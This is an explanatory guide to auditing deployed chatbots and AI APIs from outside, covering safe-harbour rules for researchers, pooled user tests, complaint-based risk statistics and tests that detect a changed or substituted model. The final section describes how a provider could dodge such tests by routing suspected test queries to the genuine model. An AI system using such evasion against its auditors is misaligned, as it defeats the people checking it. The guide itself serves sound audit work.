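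Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* argues that leading AI companies' terms prohibit independent safety research, and that researchers who do it risk bans or even legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise that companies won't punish research done in good faith. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* offers companies wording for such a promise. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue over good-faith research on its own systems, and exempts that research from any terms that would restrict it. But companies don't have to adopt it, and it covers only research that people report to the company while the programme is running.

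The US Copyright Office concluded that a related law, which forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, doesn't apply to some common ways of testing AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that this conclusion isn't an exemption, and that other techniques may still be illegal.

None of this is likely to affect someone who types a few dozen questions into their own account, since the rules quoted above on extracting data mainly cover automation. A person running several invented accounts is more likely to be banned than sued. Hassan should keep her real account out of the experiment, at least by using a separate browser profile, because a provider that links it to the test accounts could close it too, and she would lose her saved chats.

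## Comparing answers among real users

Hassan's test accounts would each have a few weeks of invented history, while her neighbours' accounts have years of real history. The neighbours could all ask her question about painkillers this evening, and twenty accounts would allow a much stronger permutation test than the eight she planned to run alone. People who use a chatbot for different things also suspect different faults. Harvey and colleagues, who tested Amazon's assistant with the company's own example questions, regard collecting prompts from actual users as the gold standard. But Hassan would have less control over the test. Some people paste the wrong text or forget a setting, and those who send in their answers may not be typical.

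### The same questions in 800 accounts

For *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 questions and copied the answers into a survey. According to the paper's preprint, ChatGPT users had to switch memory on for the study.

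Nine questions were requests for five recommendations each, on subjects such as haircuts, films, credit cards and neighbourhoods. Two came from the medical part of MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and two were about whether an action was ethically acceptable. For comparison, the researchers used the API to send the same questions repeatedly, without any user history, to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the models they had asked participants to use.

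Real users got more varied recommendations than the API gave on all nine subjects. When users asked which companies they might like, Tesla appeared in 35% of the answers in their own accounts, compared with 93% of API answers. Patagonia appeared in 37%, compared with 91%. One medical question produced all four possible answers in users' accounts. But the researchers had picked questions because the API answers to them already varied, so this doesn't show how often a user's account changes a factual answer.

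The design also can't show that personal history caused the variety, because the API and the chat product can differ even with memory off. Each participant asked each question only once, so if Tesla was missing from someone's list, the cause may have been their account or chance. Only having the same person repeat the question could separate the two.

*Personalization in Practice* (Wang, Beeghly and colleagues) analyses what appears to be the same set of answers. Of the 400 ChatGPT users, 162 had no saved memories, so saved memories can't explain any variation in their answers. Location probably explains some of it. Leaving out chains, 59% of ChatGPT's restaurant suggestions and 81% of Gemini's were local to the user. On other subjects, nearly everyone got the same advice. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of the 387 users who asked what cuisine to cook.

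The researchers also made 22 planned comparisons between groups for each chatbot, mostly by gender or race. Most showed no significant difference after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, and Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighbourhoods. Preliminary evidence suggests that men got cards with slightly higher fees and neighbourhoods with slightly higher incomes. With only about 200 people in each group, the comparisons could have missed small differences.

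When the researchers ran the same comparisons with invented user profiles, the differences between groups were much larger. This is a good reason to use real accounts, because someone who tests only invented users may find a bias that real users rarely encounter.

### How Twitter users tested image cropping

People can also run an audit together without a researcher in charge. Shen and colleagues call this everyday algorithm auditing, in which users detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour through their normal use of it. One of their main examples is Twitter's photo-cropping software, which predicted where people would look first in a picture and positioned the preview around that point.

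In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only the lighter-skinned man who had posted it. He posted a mirror image, in case the result depended on which side he was on, and the preview showed him again. Another user put Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long picture, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the reason, users swapped the two men's ties, and McConnell still appeared. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

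These were good paired tests, because users tested each rival explanation with a new picture that could have confirmed it. But swapping positions and ties only retests one pair of faces. A user pointed out at the time that single examples couldn't establish a pattern. An independent experiment with 92 pairs of faces on plain white backgrounds found the opposite preference, with the software choosing Black faces more often.

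According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company had tested the software before launch, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, and found no bias. After the complaints, three Twitter employees ran a much larger test, described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021). They joined random pairs of celebrity photos, 10,000 pairs for each comparison, and recorded which face the software chose. It chose the white face over the Black one 54% of the time and the woman over the man 58% of the time, based on the overall differences from an even split reported in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

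If the faces in the first test had produced the same 54–46 split, 200 trials would have had only about a 20% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required about 1,200 trials. The users had therefore found a real bias that the company's check was too small to detect reliably. But some were wrong about gender, as they had posted examples in which the software favoured men. Yee and colleagues also found little support for the complaint that it focused on women's bodies. In 100 photos of each gender, it centred on something other than the head at most three times, usually a number on a sports shirt or a badge.

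Anyone who saw only the most popular posts would also have overestimated the racial bias. At 54–46, the software chose the Black face in nearly half of all mixed pairs. The bias also seemed to depend on how the test was set up. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. They suggest, but have not proved, that the software favoured strong contrast and that most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds. That explanation would fit the opposite result on white backgrounds.

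In 2021, Twitter stopped automatically cropping photos with standard proportions in its phone apps. Users got the change they wanted without measuring the bias themselves.

### Faults that experts hadn't looked for

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) reports on 23 people who looked for harmful behaviour in online systems. In a first interview, each person searched Google Images and described what they noticed. The researchers chose some of the searches because they already knew of a bias in the results. They included "wedding" partly because the results lacked same-sex couples, and many participants pointed out that disabled people were missing too.

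In the next phase, participants kept a diary for 14 days and submitted 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. One person found that a search for "person with disability" returned mainly people with canes or wheelchairs, and another found that "engineers" returned mostly civil engineers. In the last phase, groups of three to five people discussed a selection of the reports and wrote up the most important ones together.

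Only 77 of the 160 reports described something both harmful and caused by an algorithm, so about half were little more than leads. The total also doesn't measure how common such faults are, because the researchers paid $5 per report, up to $30.

Lam, Gordon and colleagues built IndieLabel to let people without technical skills examine a whole system. In *End-User Audits* (2022), they tried it on Perspective API, software that publishers use to detect toxic comments. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), a participant first rates about 20 comments, from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel uses these ratings to predict how the same person would rate a much larger collection, then shows them where Perspective disagrees with the predictions. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

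The 17 participants found the same problems as earlier expert audits, plus some that experts had largely missed. Perspective often failed to flag veiled hate, and it flagged slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. A prediction based on 20 ratings can be wrong, so participants still had to read the comments before reporting them. Participants also disagreed. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others objected to it in any context. Perspective can't satisfy both groups, and neither view shows that the software has made a mistake.

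Neither of these studies tested a chatbot, but the same division of labour would suit testing one. People can look for faults in its answers on the subjects they know best, and others can then check whether they get the same fault when using their own accounts.

### Why everyone should ask at the same time

The clearest example of a coordinated test involved grocery prices rather than a chatbot. In September 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested whether the US delivery service Instacart showed different shoppers different prices. In four tests over video calls and one in a conference room, shoppers chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets and took screenshots of the prices.

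According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), 74% of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. One basket from a Safeway store in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper.

Shoppers checked prices at the same time, so Instacart couldn't attribute the differences to grocery prices changing from day to day. They chose collection at the store where possible, which reduced the risk that delivery would affect the price. The session in the conference room was a test of whether the shoppers' locations mattered, and its results looked the same as those from the video calls. Shoppers also fell into distinct groups, a pattern that copying errors wouldn't produce. At one Target store, nearly all of them belonged to one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price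 for every product.

The test showed less about why a particular shopper saw higher prices. Age, race, gender and income made no significant difference, which fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to prices at random. But only 193 of the 437 submissions were complete and correct enough to use, so the test could have missed a small effect. Instacart announced on 22 December that it was ending the programme, according to Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

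When a group of users compares a chatbot's answers, each person has to ask the same question several times, because the answers may differ only through random sampling. Shoppers comparing prices don't have this problem, since two who see different prices at the same moment have found a real difference.

### A protocol for pooling transcripts

Suppose Hassan persuades 40 people to ask her question about painkillers. Half of them often discuss their health with the chatbot, and the other half never do. They could proceed as follows.

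1. Before anyone sends a request, write down the hypothesis, what counts as a refusal, how many times each person will ask, and which submissions the group will leave out.
2. Send everyone the question as text to paste. Retyping introduces differences in spelling and punctuation, and the model may react to them.
3. Agree on a time and have everyone start within a few minutes of it. Record the time and time zone of each request, so that the group can spot an update or a fault halfway through.
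4. To separate out the effect of personalisation, ask five times in ordinary chats and five times in temporary chats without it, using a new chat each time and a random order.
5. Note the model name on the screen, the plan, the app or website, the country, and the settings for memory, custom instructions and web search. The name may not reveal every case of routing, but a group can at least avoid comparing people who chose different models.
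6. Save the full conversation as text. A screenshot can leave out an earlier message that explains the answer.
7. Remove personal data before sharing anything. Replace names, employers and addresses with the same placeholders throughout, and keep the original privately in case someone questions the copy.
8. Submit every answer, including the dull ones. Someone who doesn't know which group each answer came from should then score them.

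Participants should read their settings instead of asking the chatbot about them. In the study by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, 39% of the ChatGPT users who had put their name in the custom instructions got a reply saying that ChatGPT didn't know their name. So asking the chatbot what it remembers is only a rough check of whether a test account's history has taken effect.

Links to shared chats save some copying but often fail. When researchers checked 50 links from *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, 15 didn't work and 3 led to the wrong question. Anyone who opens a link also sees the conversation with any personal details still in it.

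The answer can include those details even when the question doesn't, because the chatbot may justify its advice with something it remembers. The memory logs that participants shared with Wang, Beeghly and colleagues included health histories, illegal drug use and information about friends and their children. The researchers published the lists of recommendations but not the full answers to those questions, because they didn't trust existing methods to remove everything that could identify someone. Hassan's group could similarly publish only the scores, while a few trusted members keep the cleaned transcripts.

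The group also has to decide whether to recruit more people or collect more answers from each. Let k be the number of accounts in each group and m the number of answers from each account. If s is the spread of the true refusal rates between accounts, and w is the average variance of a single answer within an account, the standard error of a group's average refusal rate is:

√[(s² + w/m) / k]

Adding more accounts reduces both terms, while collecting more answers per account reduces only the second. The table is based on an assumed average refusal rate of 20% across accounts, with a typical spread of 15 percentage points. The last column shows the difference in refusal rates between two groups that a test would detect 80% of the time.

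| Accounts per group | Answers per account | Total answers per group | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 20 points |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 15 points |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 10 points |

For a total of 400 answers, it's much better to have 80 people ask 5 times each than 20 people ask 20 times each. With her 40 volunteers, Hassan would detect a difference only if it were large.

### Who takes part and which answers spread

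Volunteers differ from other users in ways that are hard to correct. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who filled in their form and still ended up with half as many men as women. Nobody who applied described themselves as very conservative. They suspect that a study of bias attracts the people whom bias affects. In Wang, Ho and Koyejo's study, 1,606 people started the survey and 800 finished. Some of the others gave up because they didn't want to log in to a chatbot or found it slow, so the results may leave out people with privacy worries or a poor connection.

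How much an unrepresentative sample matters depends on the claim. The Instacart shoppers weren't representative, which weakens any estimate of how many Americans saw higher prices, but not the finding that some people saw higher prices than others. Comparing two groups of volunteers is also risky if the people who join from one group are mainly those who have already had a bad experience.

Viral examples are worse, because people choose what to post after seeing the answer. Suppose 500 people with foreign names and 500 others ask Hassan's question, and the chatbot refuses 50 people in each group. If a post about discrimination spreads mainly among people with foreign names, perhaps 40 of their refusals will appear in the replies, but only 10 from the other group. The thread would then contain four times as many refusals from people with foreign names, although the chatbot had treated both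 groups alike.

The attention a suspicion gets is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Guests on the travel site Booking.com found that a hotel's score couldn't fall below 2.5 out of 10, even if they chose the worst rating for everything. Anyone could check this, but Shen and colleagues report that it got little publicity. Business owners' accusation that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of firms that didn't advertise got far more publicity, and was the subject of lawsuits that failed for lack of evidence. A popular thread can provide a hypothesis and a list of volunteers, but the group needs to test the hypothesis with new requests. Drawing conclusions from complaints alone requires different methods.

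Hassan should therefore sign people up before they ask the question and keep count of those who never report back. If 15 of the 20 people in one group ask once each and report back, and 6 of them got a refusal, the refusal rate among those who reported is 40%. But if the other five also asked once and didn't report, the rate for all 20 could be anywhere from 30%, if none of them got a refusal, to 55%, if all of them did.

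## Turning individual complaints into evidence of a pattern

Hassan can at least count the people in her group who never reported back, but a complaints database includes only people who felt harmed, knew where to complain and took the trouble. If 300 older users complain that a chatbot gave them bad medical advice, they could be 300 out of 400 or 300 out of a million, so you can't work out the rate of harm from the database alone, for older users or for anyone else.

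*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an analyst can still use such a database to find out whether one group suffers more harm than average. The analyst also needs, from other sources, the group's share of all users and an upper limit on how much more readily its members complain.

### From complaints to relative risk

Suppose people over 65 make up 10% of a chatbot's users and send in 20% of the complaints. Either they suffer more harm than other users, or they send more complaints for the same amount of harm. Bayes' rule separates the two:

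share of reports / share of users = relative risk × relative readiness to report

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the rate among all users. Readiness to report is the number of reports per case of harm, and the last factor, relative readiness, is the group's readiness divided by that of all users. If the left side is at least β and the group's relative readiness is at most b, then the relative risk is at least β/b.

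In the paper's example, b is 1.25, so each group sends in at most 25% more reports per case of harm than average. If a test shows that a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, its relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, meaning its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

Mistaken complaints count towards b too, since a group that often reports harmless answers has more reports per case of harm. The analyst can't work out b from the complaints alone, so they have to assume a value or estimate it from other data. A cautiously high value makes large groups hard to test. If women are half of the users, their share of the reports can be at most twice their share of the users, so with b at 1.5 the method could never show a relative risk above 1.33 for them.

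### Testing reports as they arrive

Complaints come in one at a time, so an analyst who wants to catch a problem early will check the ratio repeatedly. As in Hassan's paired test, repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the risk from 5% to about 19%, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is eventually certain. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) explains that a sequential test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level, however long the test runs.

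Dai and colleagues tried two tests. The first, a sequential Z-test, counts the reports from a group and compares the total with a threshold. The threshold is the number expected if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users, plus a margin for chance. As reports accumulate, the margin grows more slowly than the total. If a group has 10% of the users, β is 1.75, and the risk of any false alarm across 20 groups is set at 5%, the group would have to send 41 of the first 100 reports (41%) to trigger an alarm, or 251 of the first 1,000 (about 25%). A looser version has a smaller margin and raises alarms sooner, but its limit on the risk of false alarms is only approximate.

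The second test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that each new report will come from the group. The odds are fair if the group's share of reports is β times its share of users. With the same figures and the largest allowed stake, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.825, and any other report multiplies it by 0.825. If the group's share of reports is no higher than β times its share of users, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. For 20 groups, a Bonferroni correction raises the £20 target to £400. Software adjusts the stake after each report, raising it when the group keeps appearing.

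*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) had already used this approach to monitor whether a system treats groups equally. Its test compares outcomes between groups directly, while the version for complaints needs only the reports and each group's share of users.

### Young men and the COVID-19 vaccine

Dai and colleagues first applied the tests to real reports in VAERS, the US database of health problems after vaccination. They looked at reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart) after COVID-19 vaccination and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. They took each group's share of the vaccinated population from national vaccination figures.

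With β at 2 and a 10% risk of a false alarm, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The strict Z-test needed 69 reports for the men and 530 for the boys. Published studies later confirmed that both groups have a raised risk. With β at 3, the betting test still flagged the men, after 80 reports. That result implies that their relative risk was at least 2.4, if the men reported at most 1.25 times as readily as average.

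Hindsight helped the researchers, who chose to look at myocarditis after doctors' case reports had already pointed to it. The government figures gave age and sex separately, so the researchers estimated the number of vaccinated young men by assuming that the two were unrelated.

### Mortgage refusals with simulated complaints

The second experiment used real loan decisions and simulated complaints. Dai and colleagues took 2019 applications to three of the largest US mortgage lenders, in which the news site The Markup had found racial disparities. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and modelled three ways refused applicants might complain. The table shows the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

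| Who complains most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Relative risk of first group flagged | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | Relative risk of first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused, equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In the case with 16,425 reports, one of the 100 trials ended without an alarm.)

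The betting test did well even when most complaints came from people a lender might reasonably refuse. The looser Z-test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and the worst pattern of complaints, it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. In that simulation, one group sent in 2.7 times the average number of reports per case of harm, so an alarm at 1.6 did not guarantee any particular level of harm.

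A high relative risk in this experiment can also occur without discrimination. The researchers divided the number of healthy applicants refused in each group by the group's total number of applicants, so a group with a larger share of healthy applicants would score higher even if the lenders treated everyone alike.

### Why chatbot complaints are harder

Neither experiment involved a chatbot. Applicants know when they have been refused, and doctors can diagnose myocarditis, but people often fail to notice when a chatbot's answer is biased. People don't report harm they don't notice, so if one group is less likely to notice it, the method will understate that group's risk.

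The method also needs the make-up of the user base, information that mainly the provider has. Outsiders can estimate it from surveys, but any error in the estimate makes the ratio wrong. If over-65s are 15% of users but the analyst believes they are 10%, they will seem over-represented by 50% even if they complain in proportion to their numbers. The relevant population may also be narrower than all users. For complaints about medical advice, it is the people who ask for medical advice, and even a provider would have to analyse conversations to count them by age.

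Complaints can also lack basic information about the people concerned. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 reports of harm to mental health collected by a support group, the Human Line Project. Of the 80 people whose gender was recorded, 55 were male. If half of all chatbot users were male, men would be over-represented by a factor of about 1.4. But only 6 of the 95 people who wrote about themselves gave a gender. The form for relatives includes the question "What is your gender?" among questions about the affected person, so some relatives may have given their own. The content of the reports also depended on who wrote them. The share mentioning isolation differed by 54 percentage points between people writing about themselves and people writing about someone else. Morrin and colleagues treat the data as an early warning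 and draw no conclusions about how common such harm is.

News coverage can also distort the test, but only when it reaches some groups more than others. If a story makes everyone three times as likely to complain, each group's share of the reports stays the same.

In an invented example of the other case, a chatbot has 10 million users, 10% of them over 65, and each month it harms 1% of users in every age group. Normally 2% of harmed people complain, which produces 2,000 reports a month, 200 of them from older people. Then a magazine for pensioners runs a story about the chatbot's medical advice and prints the address of the complaints form. The share of harmed older people who complain rises to 6%, and nothing else changes.

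Older people now send 600 of the 2,400 monthly reports, or 25%, which is 2.5 times their share of users. The strict Z-test described above, with β at 1.75, would typically raise an alarm after about 1,000 reports, in less than two weeks. An analyst who had assumed a b of 1.25 would announce that older people suffer harm at least 40% more often than average, when their true relative risk is exactly 1. The test correctly detected that older people were over-represented among the reports, but the analyst's assumption about b was wrong, and more reports would only have strengthened the false conclusion.

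An assumed b of 2.5 would have prevented the mistake, but β would then have to be 3.5 to show a relative risk of 1.4, so older people would have to send 35% of all reports. It would be easier to ask people on the form how they heard about it, and to check whether the imbalance existed before the story came out.

Organised campaigns also break the assumption that reports are independent of each other. One campaign opposes software that flags chatbot users' behaviour as risky. Its *Complaint toolkit* provides a template for complaints to US state attorneys general, with room for a sentence or two of personal experience. Even if everyone who uses it is sincere, a campaign like this that circulates mainly within one group can produce dozens of reports in a row from that group. In the betting example, ten in a row at the largest stake would turn £1 into about £410, enough to trigger an alarm.

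Dai and colleagues say that their method does not need reports to be strictly independent. It still needs a limit on how likely the next report is to come from a given group, and a campaign can exceed any such limit. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) points out that sequential tests of this kind normally assume genuine data, and that no useful guarantee is possible without a known limit on how much of the data is contaminated. Counting identical texts only once would help against a campaign that copies the same complaint, but people can easily have a chatbot reword each one.

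An alarm is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. For a chatbot, the next step could be a paired test or a pooled comparison of transcripts, which doesn't depend on who chose to complain.

### Which reporting channels collect the right information

The method requires a database of individual reports about a specific system, each with the date, the type of harm and the group the affected person belongs to. Few existing channels collect all of these.

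| Channel | About the person | About the system | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Line Project, form for relatives | Age, gender, country | Product | Yes |
| Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Age band, state | Company or product | Month |
| FLARE-AI, a form for reporting AI flaws | Contact details, optional tags for who was harmed | Product and version | Yes |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Whatever the news coverage mentions | Whatever the news coverage mentions | Date of the event or coverage |

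The Human Line Project comes closest to turning individual complaints into evidence of a pattern, but it covers only one kind of harm. In the FTC's records, the age listed may be that of the person who complained rather than the person harmed. One complaint published by Gizmodo came from a mother worried about her son's delusions, and the age given was 50 to 59, presumably hers.

Forms for reporting flaws mostly serve a different purpose, which is to help a developer reproduce and fix a fault. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* before building their own. The only information these systems request about the reporter is a name, an email address or an affiliation, and the survey's list of about 29 kinds of information has no entry for age, gender or race. Most of the systems collect the model's name but not its version or how the person accessed it.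 Only 3 of the 12 allow anonymous reports, so people might be put off reporting if a form also asked about their health or ethnicity.

The OECD monitor builds its entries from clusters of news articles, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), so it can't show how many ordinary users had the same bad experience. Newer proposals are more promising. The template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes the model version and lists discrimination as a type of harm, and Digital Rights Watch's *AI Harms Register* (2026) invites reports directly from Australians who have experienced harm.

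Somebody also has to analyse the reports together. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, contrast VAERS, whose staff look for unusual patterns, with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes each complaint to the company concerned. The FTC is in between. A spokesperson told FedScoop that it doesn't answer individual complaints but uses them to decide what to investigate. As of June 2026, Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that did for AI what VAERS does for vaccines.

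A provider could run a complaint database most easily because it knows the most about its users, but it could also ignore or hide the results. An outside organisation would be more independent but wouldn't know what share of users belongs to each group. One solution is to group people by something the provider can count exactly. Dai and colleagues suggest that a medical database could compare batches of a drug, and a chatbot database could similarly compare countries, subscription plans or app versions. If providers published the share of users in each group, outsiders could test for patterns in complaints without knowing anyone's age or race.

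## Detecting a changed or substituted model with repeated queries

Many people who complain about a chatbot think the model has got worse. Programmers often buy access to a model through another company and can't see whether they are getting the one they pay for. A two-sample test can check for both problems. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a reference, then checks whether the two sets differ by more than random sampling would explain.

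The reference determines what the test can show. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their models, and dozens of firms sell access to these open-weight models. A tester with a powerful enough computer can run an authentic copy as the reference and find out whether a firm is serving something else. Outsiders can't run the closed models behind ChatGPT or Claude, so their reference has to be a sample they collected earlier. It can show whether the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with. Most people suspect a decline only after it has happened, when it is too late to collect a reference.

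### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. This looked to many users like proof of the decline they had complained about.

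Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton, replied that the figures showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All the test numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so a test with only non-prime numbers would have shown a large improvement. The June version also put its code inside the marks that chat windows use to format code, and the test counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the number test with a mixture of primes and non-primes. The March version scored 84% and the June version 51%, which is about the level of guessing.

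The change wasn't covert either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI offered the two models as separate dated versions. To find a covert change, a tester has to monitor a service that keeps the same name.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared complete passages of text. They took 25 snippets from Wikipedia and had each model continue every snippet about ten times, for up to 50 tokens. To measure how similar two continuations of the same snippet are, software lines them up and counts the positions where they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), combines these counts:

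MMD = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the two samples

Suppose the prompt is for a three-word weather forecast. The reference model returns "sunny and warm" and "sunny and dry", and the service returns "cold and wet" and "cold and windy". The two answers within each sample match in two positions, while answers from different samples match only in the word "and". The MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both samples came from the same model, answers would on average be as similar between samples as within them, and the MMD would be close to zero.

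A permutation test then shows whether chance could explain the result. There are three ways to divide four answers into two pairs. The actual division gives an MMD of 2 and the other two give −1, so the p-value is one in three. Four answers are too few to rule out chance even when the separation is perfect, so the researchers collected about 250 on each side.

With samples of that size and a false positive rate of 5%, the test caught altered copies of five open models a median of 77.4% of the time when it compared tokens. Some copies had a watermark, and others were quantised, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to make them cheaper to run. An API normally returns plain text, however, and the test was weaker when it compared characters. It then caught an 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B only 7% of the time, although it always caught a swap to another company's model.

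In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 services, each consisting of one of four Llama models sold by one of nine companies. They flagged a service only if it differed from both a full-precision copy and a 16-bit copy of Meta's weights, since both are normal ways to run a model. Eleven services failed, including all of Perplexity's. In one example, three answers from Perplexity gave the same publisher and year for a book, while the authentic copy's answers varied. A lower temperature could explain that as well as different weights could. (One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper says that the company didn't know about the study before publication.)

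### Asking each question once

A service can easily recognise a test that sends every prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it sends each prompt only once. The tester sends the service 100 questions that real people have asked a chatbot, and runs an authentic copy of the model on their own computer to answer each question 100 times.

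The tester then uses the copy to score all the answers. An answer's score is the average, over its tokens, of the logarithm of each token's rank in the copy's list of likely next tokens. An answer made up entirely of the copy's top choices scores zero, and less likely tokens raise the score. The tester finds where the service's score falls among the copy's 100 scores, as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the service runs the same model, its answer is one more random draw, so its score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the others. Over many questions, the fractions should spread evenly.

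The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are. With n fractions in ascending order, r₁ to rₙ, it calculates:

ω² = 1/(12n) + the sum over i of [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With four questions, perfectly evenly spaced fractions would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give ω² = 0.02. Fractions of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61, which is significant at the 5% level. They would mean that the service's answers are less likely under the authentic copy than most of the copy's own answers.

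Zhu and colleagues tested this on three small open models, mixing the models' answers with answers from altered copies in proportions from none to all. Averaged over these proportions, the test detected 4-bit copies 39% to 64% of the time, compared with 21% to 63% for MMD with the same number of requests. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. Both tests showed that Llama-3.2 3B behaved differently at the hosting companies Nebius and Novita than on the researchers' own machine.

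### When only some answers come from the substitute

A provider could save money by using a cheaper model for only some requests, so most of the answers a tester collects would still come from the advertised model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* using 8-bit copies of two large Llama models. When a fifth of the answers came from the copy, the MMD test flagged a substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it did for an honest provider.

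A provider could also watch for signs of a test, such as repeated prompts or questions from well-known benchmarks, and send those requests to the real model. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues told three models from other companies, in a hidden instruction, that they were Meta's LLaMA, and all three then identified themselves much less reliably.

The rank-based test makes this kind of evasion harder because its questions look like normal traffic and never repeat, so a provider that can't identify them has to treat them like any other requests. But if the substitute answers 10% of requests, only about ten of the 100 fractions contain any evidence. Zhu and colleagues also haven't tried the test against a provider that knows how it works and reroutes the prompts most likely to reveal the substitution.

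Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in *API-TAIL* that honest providers of the same model choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees, or add a default system prompt. When the researchers set thresholds that tolerated these differences, their adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests detected none of the cases in which another model answered 10% of 200 requests.

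Their own test also needs an authentic copy of the model, which is used to score how surprising each answer is. Software adjusts the scores for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still extreme. The adjustment helps because a different temperature shifts all the scores together, while a substitute that answers only some of the queries leaves a few outliers. The test flags a service when the count exceeds a threshold, which is between five and eight in 200 depending on the set-up. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but never in one setting where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. The false positive rate was at most 7% on each of 26 ordinary services.

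### Tests that need a single token

Some APIs return text along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the one token the software draws. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the top 5 to 20 candidates. They do this about ten times, average the values for each candidate, and repeat the whole process later.

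The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages. If the value for "Hello" moves from −1.0 to −1.3 and the value for "I" from −2.0 to −1.9, the statistic is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. The values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so a permutation test is again used to check whether the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

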